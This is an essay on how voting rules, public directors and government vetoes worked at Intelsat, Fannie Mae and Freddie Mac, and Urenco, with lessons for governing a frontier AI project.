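For some decisions, the margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 votes if the committee had not agreed after 60 days. This lowered the threshold to 69.5, so members other than the United States needed more than 30.5 votes to block a decision. Europe had exactly 30.5, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly the 8.5 that Comsat needed. Because the numbers match exactly, the negotiators probably chose the margin to prevent Europe from blocking decisions alone.

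| Members opposed | Votes | First 60 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 | Blocks | Blocks |
| All of Europe | 30.5 | Blocks | Cannot block |
| Europe and Japan | 32.5 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Britain, France and West Germany | 20.6 | Cannot block | Cannot block |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | Cannot block | Cannot block |

Even in the first 60 days, Europe could block a proposal only if it lost fewer than four of its votes, so the block failed if Britain, France or West Germany changed sides. After day 60, the Europeans needed votes from outside Europe. Japan's two would have been enough to block a proposal permanently.

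The falling threshold therefore gave Canada, Australia and Japan considerable bargaining power. If the Europeans opposed it, Comsat needed the votes of all three countries. Its other option was to split the Europeans, but Britain's 8.4 votes alone were 0.1 short of what Comsat needed.

The delay was fairly short in practice. In 1968 the committee met about once every eight weeks, so a united Europe could hold up a decision for roughly one meeting. Europe also could not prevent meetings by staying away, because a quorum needed 8.5 votes beyond the largest member's, and Comsat, Canada, Australia and Japan together had just enough votes to meet it.

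This deadlock rule applied only to the choice of satellites for basic global coverage, which the founders hoped to achieve in late 1967, and to budgets, contracts and launches for that system and for the experimental satellite of 1965. Prices, Comsat's fee and satellites for later phases always needed the margin of 12.5. For general ground station standards, the founders instead chose a default rule that let the committee approve stations one at a time if it could not agree on the standards.

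### The floor under the American vote

Every new member reduced the existing members' shares. The United States protected itself with a 17% cap on the combined original shares of all countries that were not on the first list. The founders would therefore keep at least 83% of their original shares, so the US share could not fall below about 50.6% (61% × 0.83). Forethought gives the guaranteed minimum as 50.5%.

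Forethought says that this floor guaranteed an American veto, but any share above 43.75% would have let the United States veto reserved matters. If the United States had *u* of the 100 votes, the other members had 100 − *u* and needed *u* + 12.5 to pass something without it, which was possible only if *u* was 43.75 or less. Staying above 50% gave the United States the power to pass all ordinary decisions alone.

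Growth in membership was worse for Europe. Comsat still needed only 12.5 votes from other members, while the number of votes held outside Europe and the United States rose. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the total, they could supply those 12.5 votes together with Canada, Australia and Japan, even if every European member refused. By the end of 1968 the American share had fallen to about 53%, which implies that newcomers had about 13%. Europe could no longer block any of the 14 reserved matters, including those for which the threshold never fell.

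Europe could still try to win over some newcomers. But a blocking minority that depends on a fixed margin can disappear as a body grows, even if nobody amends the rules. A hybrid body that expects to admit more companies or governments should state its margins as a fraction of the votes that the largest member does not hold.

### The manager with the most votes

Comsat also managed the satellite system. It drafted the budgets, recommended which satellites to buy, ran the tenders and operated the satellites. The committee had to approve contracts above $500,000, but it worked from Comsat's evaluations. Comsat's representative alternated between serving as chairman and vice-chairman of the committee.

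The reserved matters gave the other members some protection. For example, Comsat could not set its own fee without 12.5 votes from them. But they could not replace Comsat as manager, because the agreement named it and gave them no power to choose another company.

As Comsat's deputy representative on the committee, Colino saw that the company's managers usually told the other members what they had already done instead of asking what they thought. He summarised the attitude as "this is to tell you we did it". In 1968 the consultants Booz Allen reported that members felt bullied and ignored, which Colino called completely accurate. He and a colleague had proposed letting the committee elect its chairman freely, since Comsat had a veto anyway, but Comsat's leaders refused for about two years.

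Members suspected Comsat of giving unnecessary work to its own laboratories at their expense, and Colino said they were right. They also suspected that it had designed the Intelsat IV satellites partly to reuse the design for a separate American system. Comsat denied this, but Colino said it was true and had saved Comsat money. By the time of the interview, Colino ran Intelsat and was often in dispute with Comsat, so he had some reason to be harsh. But he was also describing a policy he had helped carry out.

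A frontier AI company would probably want both roles too, because its staff would already know how to train and run the models. The other members would then need independent tests even more, because the company would both write the proposals and supply the evidence for them.

### An agreement with a duty to renegotiate

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they expected better ones later. In February 1964 American officials predicted that no European country would be able to launch communications satellites for several years. They wrote in their position paper (in the State Department's *Communication Satellites*) that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years". They also expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting Comsat manage the interim one.

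The interim agreement set a timetable for permanent arrangements. The committee had to report on them by January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The permanent terms were meant to take effect by January 1970. They had to protect members' investments and let every country contribute to general policy.

The permanent agreements took effect in February 1973, three years late. The delay was partly due to the default rule, under which the interim agreement stayed in force until a permanent one replaced it. Comsat therefore kept its powers while the talks continued. Colino, one of Comsat's negotiators, recalled its chairman praising the team for delaying the new agreements by years.

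The members still capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff in a transition that lasted until 1979. Colino thought Comsat could have kept the role for longer if it had been less stubborn in 1964, for instance by allowing a small international secretariat for languages and conferences. Comsat did keep some technical work under contract until 1982.

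The new agreement also replaced the old margins with two-thirds rules. In a new assembly of governments, each country had one vote, and substantive matters needed two thirds of the votes cast. On the board of governors, which replaced the committee, votes still depended on use of the system. If the governors could not agree unanimously, a substantive proposal could pass with the support of either at least four governors together holding two thirds of the weighted votes, or all but three governors, whatever their voting weight.

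Under the first of these rules, a member with 40% of the votes could block a proposal alone, because the others had only 60%. The second rule let the others overcome that block if they were nearly unanimous. The United States therefore needed at least three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a proposal. A hybrid body could use a similar rule to stop a dominant company from blocking a budget that nearly all the other members support. The rule would be less suitable for safety decisions, because the lone objector may be the only member who understands the problem.

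Intelsat's duty to renegotiate gave Comsat, the stronger side, a reason to stall, although such a duty seems useful when nobody knows how a technology will develop. Comsat would have had more reason to finish the talks on time if the American share had fallen automatically after January 1970. A government negotiating with an AI company should expect the same problem unless some of the company's powers lapse on a fixed date.

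### What the unanimous votes show

Forethought reports that the interim committee made most of its decisions unanimously. Any disagreements do not seem to have stopped the programme for long. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. By February 1969 it had 67 members, up from the 19 countries on the original list.

The unanimous votes are weaker evidence that members were content. Comsat could win any ordinary vote alone, so voting against it would only have put an objection on record. On some reserved matters, the Europeans knew that a block would probably last only 60 days, so they may have given way without a vote, as Blake and Payton would expect. Comsat's own board was also nearly always unanimous, even though some of the directors were Comsat's competitors.

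A better test is what members did when they could change the rules. They took management away from Comsat and cut the American vote, which fits Colino's account of their resentment. But they kept weighted voting and special majorities, so they presumably objected more to how much power Comsat had than to the basic design. They also stayed in the organisation, though this is hard to interpret because for years they had no comparable system to join.

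The rules therefore worked better at preventing deadlock than at making a dominant member listen. The falling threshold's contribution is harder to judge. It may have encouraged early compromise even if nobody waited the full 60 days, but the United States also had the only available rockets and the best technology, so Europe might have given way under almost any voting rule.

### How satellites differ from AI

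Forethought, which proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", acknowledges that AI differs from satellites in several ways. AI has greater potential benefits. Its military uses are also more important, and armed forces mostly built separate satellite systems. Governments were more involved in developing satellites than they have been in developing AI. The United States also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, which might give those allies a stronger position than Europe had in 1964.

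A satellite link across the Atlantic was useless without a ground station on the other side, so the United States needed other countries' consent. AI models don't require foreign cooperation in the same way, because a company can offer one over the internet to users in countries that have no part in controlling it. The company's own government can regulate it or refuse to buy from it, but a foreign government would have less to bargain with.

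Intelsat also had an obvious way to divide the votes, by each member's use of the system. Telephone traffic was easy to measure, and the countries that used the system most paid most of the cost. Dividing votes by use would make less sense for a frontier AI project, because a dangerous model could harm people who had never used it. This rule would also give the most votes to members with the most to gain from a quick release.

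Intelsat's failures were mostly expensive and easy to see. The first launch of an Intelsat III satellite failed in September 1968 because of a rocket fault, and a second satellite reached orbit three months later. Members had agreed not to hold Comsat or each other liable for such losses, which was reasonable when the losses fell mainly on them. An unsafe AI model could cause much more harm to outsiders, and the members might not notice the fault until after the model's release.

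This matters most for the falling threshold. Intelsat's founders wanted satellites quickly and saw delay as the main danger of disagreement. A hybrid body could sensibly copy the rule for computer purchases or an annual budget. If it also used the rule for model releases, a group opposing a release on safety grounds could lose its power to block it after 60 days, even if nobody had fixed the fault.

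## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: public directors on private boards

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American banks, which can then use the money to lend again. They keep some of the loans as investments and bundle the rest into securities, which they sell to investors with a promise to cover the payments if borrowers default. Congress created Fannie Mae as a government agency in 1938 and turned it into a shareholder-owned company in 1968. Freddie Mac, chartered in 1970, began selling shares directly to the public around 1990.

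Both companies kept federal charters, which let the President appoint five of the 18 directors on each board, according to Inman's *Former FBI director tapped for Fannie Mae board* (2007). This was a larger share than the President had at Comsat, but it carried less power because a single group, the shareholders, elected the other 13 directors.

### The implied guarantee

No law promised that the government would pay the companies' debts. Investors assumed it would, because the companies had federal charters and the housing market depended on them, so they lent to both at lower interest rates than other private companies paid. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson accepted that the government had created the ambiguity, in a September 2008 statement that CapEdge reproduces from a Freddie Mac filing. The cheap borrowing was supposed to benefit homebuyers, but a 2003 Federal Reserve study found that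 the companies benefited far more, according to the Corporate Research Project's *The Scandal in Home Mortgage Financing*.

A guarantee like this sets shareholders' interests against taxpayers'. Suppose a mortgage company has $40 billion of its shareholders' money and is considering a strategy with a 90% chance of earning $10 billion and a 10% chance of losing $150 billion. On average, the strategy loses $6 billion. But the shareholders can lose only their $40 billion, so their average gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = $5 billion. Whoever covers the rest of the loss pays an average of 0.1 × 110 = $11 billion. Lenders would normally charge more to a company that took such risks, but they have little reason to if they expect a government rescue.

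A director who cared only about the shareholders would vote for this strategy. An AI company could be in a similar position, even without a formal indemnity, if its investors believed the government would never let it fail.

### Five votes out of 18

The five presidential appointees had no veto and no staff. If a decision needed a simple majority of all 18 directors, they needed four allies to block it and five to pass their own proposal.

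The public directors had the same legal duties as the other directors, as the *Report of the Special Examination of Freddie Mac* (2003) notes. The report came from the companies' safety regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO). Fannie Mae had chosen to follow Delaware company law, under which directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. OFHEO's rules also required the boards to keep the companies safe and sound, which protected taxpayers indirectly. But no rule required the public directors to put taxpayers ahead of the company and its shareholders when their interests conflicted.

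Some appointees were supposed to represent the housing industry. A White House list on the American Presidency Project's site describes President George W. Bush's five appointees to Fannie Mae's board as representatives of real estate, mortgage lending, homebuilding, community interests and the public. The first three groups generally earn more when Fannie Mae buys more mortgages. A hybrid body for AI could have the same problem if its "public" seats went to the project's large customers, who would want new models quickly.

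Freddie Mac's appointees served for an average of 14.6 months between 1998 and 2003, and none had chaired a permanent committee since 1990. By contrast, ten of the 13 directors elected by shareholders stayed for 12 years. OFHEO thought both patterns weakened the board, because the appointees rarely stayed long enough to learn the business and the long-serving directors had become too comfortable with the managers.

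### What the boards knew

OFHEO examined Freddie Mac after the company announced in January 2003 that it would have to correct its accounts. Freddie Mac had moved profits from good years into later ones to look steadier than it was, and the corrections came to about $5 billion.

Three executives who had all served on the board controlled what the other directors saw. In "dry runs", they reviewed every presentation, even the internal auditor's reports to the audit committee, and decided what to leave out. One outside director told OFHEO that if he called an employee, the employee had to report it, and the chief executive would call the director five minutes later. The board held only five regular meetings a year because the chief executive had promised board recruits in 1990 that the job would not take much of their time.

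But the directors had some clear warnings. In June 1999 managers told them at least three times that the company was making transactions to smooth its income. According to handwritten notes of the meeting, one director asked only "how transparent smoothing of growth would be to others." In September 2000 the internal auditors lowered their rating of the company's financial controls by two grades, to "marginal", and the audit committee's chairman warned the full board of a high risk that the accounts would need correcting. The directors approved a plan to fix the controls, but took another 18 months to tie part of senior managers' bonuses to the result.

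The misconduct came to light only after Freddie Mac replaced Arthur Andersen, its auditor since 1970, in 2002. OFHEO therefore suggested it might require both companies to change auditors periodically. A hybrid AI body could likewise change its outside evaluators every few years.

OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006) described the company's directors as well qualified but the board as passive and complacent. It estimated that Fannie Mae had overstated its income and capital by $10.6 billion. Managers had adjusted the accounts to hit their earnings targets exactly, and more than $52 million of the $90 million that the chief executive, Franklin Raines, earned from 1998 to 2003 depended on those targets.

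Fannie Mae is a better test of whether longer terms would have helped, because its five presidential appointees all served from 2001 to 2004. Two of them sat on the audit committee, and one of these, a lawyer named Taylor Segue, also joined the compensation committee in 2003. He and two directors elected by shareholders then sat on both committees. On the audit committee they received reports that the company was hitting its targets, and on the compensation committee they saw how bonuses depended on those targets. OFHEO found nothing in the minutes to suggest that any of the three had questioned the connection. This evidence suggests that it made little difference whether the president or shareholders had chosen a director.

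OFHEO was not neutral about Fannie Mae, which had tried to get OFHEO's director replaced. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices company accounts, agreed in December 2004 that Fannie Mae had broken accounting rules in two important areas. Freddie Mac paid a $125 million penalty in 2003, according to OFHEO, and Fannie Mae paid $400 million in 2006 to settle with both agencies (OFHEO 2006). The companies paid these penalties from their own funds, so shareholders bore much of the cost of what the managers had done.

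### A regulator that needed its budget approved

When Congress created OFHEO in 1992, Fannie Mae won two important concessions, according to the 2006 report: weaker powers for the regulator and a budget that Congress had to approve every year. Fannie Mae's lobbyists then worked to keep the agency poorly funded. OFHEO believed the aim was to make it so dependent on Fannie Mae for information and expertise that the company would in effect regulate itself. The outside directors depended on the managers in much the same way.

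Fannie Mae's lawyers routinely argued that OFHEO had no authority for whatever it proposed. They objected when it hired outside consultants, and they tried to set other agencies against it. The company also suggested that members of Congress could face criminal sanctions if they published data on its executives' pay. In a November 2004 memo, its chief operating officer, Daniel Mudd, recalled the old days when "we always won, we took no prisoners".

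The lobbying intensified after OFHEO began examining Fannie Mae in 2003. In April 2004 a congressional request led to an investigation of how OFHEO was conducting the examination. OFHEO later found a nearly identical draft of the request on Fannie Mae's computers, and the company's chief lobbyist admitted under oath that Fannie Mae had instigated it. That autumn the lobbyists tried to get Congress to withhold $10 million from OFHEO until it had a new director. Congress dropped the cut but passed a non-binding call to dismiss the director.

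The founders of a hybrid AI body could guard against similar pressure by fixing the safety budget for several years at a time, or by requiring the public members' consent for any cut.

### The empty seats

By May 2007 all ten presidential seats were vacant. The Bush administration had left them empty because it opposed having federal appointees on the boards, according to Inman's *Correction* (2007). Fannie Mae's last five presidential appointees had left in 2004. In December 2003 OFHEO had recommended that Congress abolish the seats. It called them an anachronism because the appointees' terms were too short for them to play a meaningful role.

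The administration wanted a stronger regulator and may also have left the seats vacant to pressure Congress. It likewise blocked new public-interest directors at the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-chartered lenders, for three years while it pushed for tougher supervision. National Mortgage News' *FHLBank Public Interest Directors Extended* reported 57 vacancies there.

The stronger regulator took years to arrive. In July 2003, OFHEO's director, Falcon (2003), sent the Senate his recommendations for strengthening the agency. A year later, 76 House Democrats accused the White House of attacking the two companies and trying to raise their borrowing costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Accused of Attacking Agencies*. In a fact sheet published after the companies collapsed, the White House (2008) blamed Congress for rejecting its proposals. But the White House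 could have filled the public directors' seats without waiting for Congress. A government that can weaken its own representation by doing nothing may do so for reasons unrelated to safety. A hybrid body therefore needs a default rule for vacancies, such as letting outgoing public members stay until their successors arrive.

### The takeover of 2008

In July 2008 Congress replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which had broader powers and did not need annual approval for its budget. The law also abolished the presidential seats. By then house prices were falling and the companies were losing money on defaulted loans. In early September the FHFA put both into conservatorship, a form of federal control meant to preserve a failing company. It dismissed both chairmen and their boards, according to National Mortgage News' *New GSE Chairmen Appointed*.

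As conservator, the FHFA has all the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers, according to its inspector general (FHFA OIG, 2019). This gave complete control to the government, which previously had five of 18 board seats, all of them vacant.

The Treasury agreed to cover the difference if either company owed more than it owned. It paid in about $191 billion, more than 60% of it to Fannie Mae. In return, it received a new class of shares that ranked ahead of all the others and paid a 10% dividend, and the right to buy 79.9% of each company's common stock for almost nothing.

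Investors who had lent to the companies were right to count on a rescue and lost nothing. Common shareholders lost nearly everything, and owners of the older preferred shares, including many banks, lost most of their investment. By 2019 the Treasury had received about $300 billion in dividends, more than it had paid in. Still, taxpayers had carried the risk for decades without charging for it, and nobody in 2008 could be sure the Treasury would get its money back.

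### The shareholders' lawsuits

In August 2012, when the companies were becoming profitable again, the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the 10% dividend with a requirement that the companies pay nearly all their profits to the Treasury. Shareholders sued because this left them almost nothing, however well the companies did.

The Supreme Court decided the main case, *Collins v. Yellen*, in June 2021. The shareholders argued that a conservator had to preserve a company's assets and could not hand over its profits. The Court held instead that the law allowed the FHFA to act in the public's interest even when this was not best for the companies, a freedom the presidential directors had never had.

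The shareholders also argued that the FHFA's structure was unconstitutional because the President could dismiss its director only for good cause. The Court agreed but did not cancel the sweep. It sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether the restriction had harmed the shareholders. President Biden replaced the director the same day.

Other shareholders sued for breach of contract. In August 2023 a federal jury in Washington found that the FHFA had violated their reasonable expectations when it agreed to the sweep, and awarded them several hundred million dollars. So the shareholders could claim compensation even though the FHFA had the legal power to agree to the sweep. A government that might take emergency control of an AI project should settle in advance what investors would receive, to avoid litigation that could last a decade.

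### The regulator as chairman

*Collins* gave the President control over the FHFA's director, who controls both companies. In March 2025, three days after taking office as director, Bill Pulte removed eight of Fannie Mae's directors and six of Freddie Mac's and appointed four people to each board, according to The Real Deal's *Trump-appointed FHFA director overhauls Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac boards* (2025). He made himself chairman of both. The FHFA's general counsel also joined both boards, and another new Fannie Mae director had worked for Pulte's investment firm (National Mortgage News' *New FHFA chief revamps Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac's boards*).

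While the conservatorship lasts, the director can overrule or replace either board. Taking the chair therefore added little to Pulte's legal power, but it gave him a direct part in decisions that his agency is supposed to check. In 2003 OFHEO warned against letting one person run a company and also chair the board that oversees it. A regulator who chairs the board has a similar conflict, and an outsider would find it harder to tell whether the agency had overlooked a problem to avoid embarrassing its director. If an official on a hybrid AI body voted to release a model, someone else should investigate any harm that followed.

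### Boards or capital?

The boards were only part of the problem. Many economists would say that the companies failed because they had too little capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) and because the guarantee let them borrow cheaply despite this. The 1992 law required capital of only 2.5% of the loans they kept and 0.45% of those they guaranteed for other investors, or $5,000 and $900 respectively for a $200,000 mortgage. Even the 30% surplus that OFHEO recommended for Freddie Mac in 2003 would have raised the $900 only to $1,170. When house prices fell across the country, losses could easily exceed these amounts.

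The timing also supports this view. The accounting scandals happened while the presidential appointees were on the boards, but many of the bad loans came later, when their seats were empty. Lockhart (2008) told the Senate in *Appointment of FHFA as Conservator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* that about 28% of Fannie Mae's new business in the first half of 2007 was in interest-only loans and Alt-A loans, which often require little proof of income. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about whether public directors could have prevented it. Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual, which had no public directors, failed in the same month.

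This argument convincingly explains why the losses were so large, but the capital requirements were themselves partly a political outcome. Congress set the minimum ratios in the law that Fannie Mae had lobbied to weaken, so OFHEO could not rewrite them when the companies grew. Better directors might have insisted on more capital than the law required, but this would have reduced returns for the shareholders, to whom they owed their loyalty.

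Capital requirements also have an advantage over board seats because they apply without a vote. A frontier AI project might similarly require that outside evaluators test every model before it is used, or that a model stop automatically if its monitoring fails. Public members would not need to win a vote each time to keep these protections, as long as a simple majority could not suspend them.

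## Urenco: governments with a veto above a company board

Governments can also take some decisions away from a company's board. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands did this in 1970 when they agreed to enrich uranium together. Their company, Urenco, now belongs in equal thirds to the British state, the Dutch state and the German utilities RWE and E.ON. Its board runs the business, but a Joint Committee of the three governments makes the decisions on a list of security matters, and each government can veto them. Each government therefore holds something like a golden share, including Germany's, which owns no part of the company.

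### Why enrichment needs a guard

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction (World Nuclear News, *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth*, 2026). Most power stations need 3% to 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. Urenco raises the percentage by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest, and the same kind of machine can make fuel or bomb material.

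Enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to enrich it for weapons. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, enriching uranium to 4.5% takes about three quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, and enriching it to 10% takes about 86%. American regulators have allowed Urenco's plant in New Mexico to enrich uranium up to 10% since September 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco USA marks first commercial LEU+ production* (2026).

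### What the committee decides

A British minister told the House of Commons in December 1969 that the companies would decide when to expand beyond their first plants, while the governments would supervise safeguards, security and agreements with other countries (Hansard, 1969). The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. The treaty gives each government one vote on the Joint Committee and requires unanimity for every decision (UK Government, *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, 1971). The company has no vote on the committee and must carry out its directives.

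| Matter | Committee's power | Nearest equivalent in a frontier AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against use in weapons | Decides | Rules on forbidden uses of a model |
| Secrecy levels and security procedures | Decides | Who may see the weights and training methods |
| Sending information, licences, equipment or materials outside the three countries | Decides on each proposal | Sharing weights or training methods abroad |
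| The company's founding documents and composition | Approves them and any change | Admitting or replacing an owner |
| Sites of major plants | Approves | Sites of data centres that hold the weights |
| Research that the governments pay for jointly | Approves | Publicly funded research |
| Agreements with other countries | Advises the governments | Admitting another government |

The list leaves out prices, dividends and the choice of chief executive. Until the companies had built their first 350 tonnes of annual capacity (measured in units of enrichment work), the committee also had to approve any clause in their main contracts that had major financial implications. An AI project could use a similar limit to give officials more say over spending in its first years than later.

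The governments' veto is not fully separate from the company's commercial decisions. It covers exports of "materials", which include enriched uranium, so one government can stop a foreign sale that the whole board wants. Plant sites bring jobs, which can give a government a purely economic reason to withhold its consent. The British and Dutch governments also earn dividends from the company whose exports they control.

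The treaty provides some protection against deadlock. If a member country's customers order more enrichment than the company wants to finance, that country can provide the rest of the money, and the company must then meet the order. A government that wants to start its own commercial centrifuge research must first offer the programme to the company, but may go ahead if the company has not accepted within four months. In an AI project, a partner that wanted more computing power could similarly pay for it without winning a budget vote.

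Disputes about what the treaty means go first to the committee, then to direct talks and finally to three arbitrators, who decide by majority. But any other government can keep a dispute from reaching the arbitrators by objecting "on security grounds". This makes the veto hardest to challenge on security matters, which are what the governments wanted it for.

### One rule for permission and for orders

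Requiring unanimity favors caution when the company needs the committee's permission, because any one of the three governments can refuse. But it also makes it harder to stop something the company is already doing, because all three must agree to the order.

Illustrative figures for the seven-member safety committee show how large the difference can be. Suppose each government independently objects to 70% of unsafe activities and 20% of safe ones. If the company needs the committee's permission to proceed, the committee lets through 2.7% of unsafe activities and blocks 49% of safe ones. If the company can proceed unless the committee orders it to stop, the committee fails to stop 66% of unsafe activities and stops 0.8% of safe ones.

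Each government can still use its own laws against a plant on its territory, so the committee is not the only protection. But a frontier AI project might have all its models in one country, which would leave the other governments without that power. Founders who copy the Almelo rule for sharing weights should therefore not copy it for halting a model.

### The American plant

In June 1989 Urenco and a group of American companies announced plans for an enrichment plant in the United States. They needed to send centrifuge secrets across the Atlantic, so any of the three governments could have blocked the project.

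The governments released the information in stages, as Dutch ministers explained to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting*. An exchange of letters covered the least secret material during the first nine months. In April 1990 a one-year agreement allowed the partners to use secrets of the highest classification to prepare their designs and licence applications. The governments could release the centrifuges themselves only under a full treaty.

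The governments had hoped to sign that treaty in the spring of 1991. They agreed on its main terms, but American officials could not decide how the US Atomic Energy Act applied, because it had detailed rules for exporting nuclear technology but none for importing it. To avoid a legal gap, the four governments extended the temporary agreement indefinitely. They signed the Treaty of Washington in July 1992, three years after the announcement, and it took effect in February 1995, according to Verdragenbank's *Establishment, construction and operation of a Uranium Enrichment installation*. The European veto made a treaty necessary, but it doesn't seem to have caused most of the delay.

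In return for their consent, the Europeans got the United States to accept limits that international law did not otherwise impose on a country with nuclear weapons. The treaty, printed in Tractatenblad's *Vestiging, bouw en exploitatie van een installatie voor de verrijking van uranium* (1992), allows only peaceful, non-explosive use of the technology and of any uranium the plant enriches. The United States may not pass the technology to any country outside the treaty, or lower its secrecy classification without European consent. These duties continue after the treaty expires, for as long as any of the technology or material remains under American control.

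They got less on inspections. The United States agreed to put the plant on a list of more than 100 sites that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could inspect, but the agency was short of money and visited only a few each year. All four governments promised to press the agency to inspect the plant permanently, which was the most they could do without its agreement.

The Americans also demanded that secret data from the plant go back to Urenco in Europe only if it contained nothing new to the company. Urenco had to write a guide to the data it expected the plant to produce, and American officials were to check periodically what Urenco had received. A company that trains its AI model in a foreign data centre could face a similar demand, and might lose access to improvements that its own engineers had made there.

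Urenco and its partners never built their planned plant in Louisiana. The treaty stayed in force, and a 2011 agreement published by the UK Government confirms that the treaty covers Urenco's later plant at Eunice, New Mexico.

### The venture with Areva

Areva, the French nuclear company, wanted to replace an old enrichment plant that did not use centrifuges. In November 2003 it signed contracts with Urenco to share a new business, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which would develop and build centrifuges for both. The contracts could not take effect without an agreement between governments, as the French government told the Assemblée nationale. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands could each refuse to agree, and France could decline their terms.

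The four governments signed the Treaty of Cardiff in July 2005, about 20 months after the contracts, and it took effect in July 2006. The European Commission also had to approve the venture under competition law, so the vetoes were probably not the only reason for the delay.

The treaty (UK Government, *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology*, 2007) set up a second committee on which all four governments vote and decisions again need unanimity. France gained a veto over transfers of ETC's technology, changes in who controls ETC and the sites of its factories. It has no vote on the original committee, so it cannot block decisions about Urenco's own enrichment business, which competes with Areva's. A hybrid AI body could admit a new government in the same way, giving it a vote on shared technology but not on the body's other decisions.

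In exchange, France agreed to keep any plant using the centrifuges under IAEA safeguards and to ensure that no such plant made uranium for weapons. The governments also promised not to support any initiative that would impede the agreed projects. If one government uses its veto for an unrelated purpose, this promise gives the others grounds for complaint, although the purpose would be difficult to prove.

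Under another clause, owning shares in ETC does not in itself entitle shareholders to see classified information. Urenco and Areva can profit from the centrifuges without learning how the machines work. The same rule would suit an AI project with outside investors, who need financial accounts and a summary of the risks but not the model weights.

### A sale that never happened

In 2013 the British and Dutch governments announced that they wanted to sell their shares in Urenco. The other owners, RWE and E.ON, were also interested in selling because Germany had decided to close its nuclear power stations. But the owners could not approve a sale on their own.

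The Treaty of Almelo lets the Joint Committee approve or block any change in the company's composition, which almost certainly includes a sale to a new owner. Germany could therefore stop Britain from selling its shares, even though the German state owned none. The governments discussed for several years how to protect the technology under private ownership, but no sale followed.

It is hard to tell how much the veto contributed. The market was also poor, and in 2020 *URENCO 1970‒2020*, by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear power, still described large overcapacity and a shrinking order book. A low price may have discouraged the sellers as much as the security conditions did. At the least, the veto prevented any owner from selling first and leaving the governments to negotiate with the buyer afterwards.

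In November 2026, Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026) relayed a report that the German government wants to buy the utilities' one-third stake in Urenco for €4 billion, which would value the company at about €12 billion. The government and the utilities declined to comment. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) describes the motive as geostrategic and suggests that military purposes may play a part, though the treaty forbids Urenco to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs.

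The other two governments would find it somewhat hard to refuse, because the treaty gives each country the right to an equal share, held either by the state or by companies it nominates. Germany's interest also suggests that a veto is of limited use to a government that wants a company to do more, since a veto can stop an export but can't make the board invest in a new plant.

### The Khan theft

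Urenco's worst failure, a leak of centrifuge technology, never came to a vote. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering laboratory that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the Almelo plant helping to translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 and later led the country's enrichment programme. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

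A Dutch government inquiry reported on the affair in 1980, more than four years after Khan had left. It concluded that Pakistan had probably obtained essential centrifuge knowledge through Khan, who had been able to see much more than his security clearance allowed.

Almost nobody was held accountable for it. In 1983, an Amsterdam court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because he had not properly received the summons. Frits Veerman, a colleague who had reported his suspicions about Khan, lost his job. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could follow him. If that is true, the Dutch government made a decision that also endangered its partners' technology, and the Joint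 Committee's unanimity rule did not prevent it.

The committee had authority over security procedures. The Dutch ministers told parliament that the Treaty of Almelo also required lost secrets to be reported, with duties similar to those in the Treaty of Washington. But the committee's three diplomats could not make sure that a subcontractor followed the rules they voted on. Independent inspections of FDO, or a safe way for Veerman to warn the British and German governments, would probably have helped more than another veto.

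### From centrifuges to model weights

Even with Khan's designs, Pakistan needed years to buy special metals and parts abroad, build the machines and learn to run them, and foreign governments could use export controls to slow it down. Someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product. They still need enough suitable chips to run it, but these are general-purpose, and the thief may already own them or be able to rent them.

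Inspectors can also count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but nobody can count the copies of a file. The promise not to pass technology to other countries would therefore be much harder to verify if the technology were model weights. Training methods are more like what Khan took, because an employee can remember them and another laboratory would need time and money to use them.

Urenco's approach to the American plant offers one way to reduce the risk. Urenco planned to make the centrifuges in Europe and have its technicians supervise their installation, so the customer would not need to learn how to build them. An AI project can go further by keeping the weights in its own data centres and giving foreign partners access over the internet. A veto over moving the weights would then apply only in rare cases, and the partners could tolerate a delay in those.

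Bodies that control frontier AI could not wait as long as Urenco did, because a centrifuge design stays useful for decades but a frontier model may be out of date within a year. If an AI agreement took three years to reach signature, as the Treaty of Washington did, a government could in effect refuse a request without voting against it. A deadline for a reasoned answer would make this harder, provided that silence counted as a refusal for anything irreversible.

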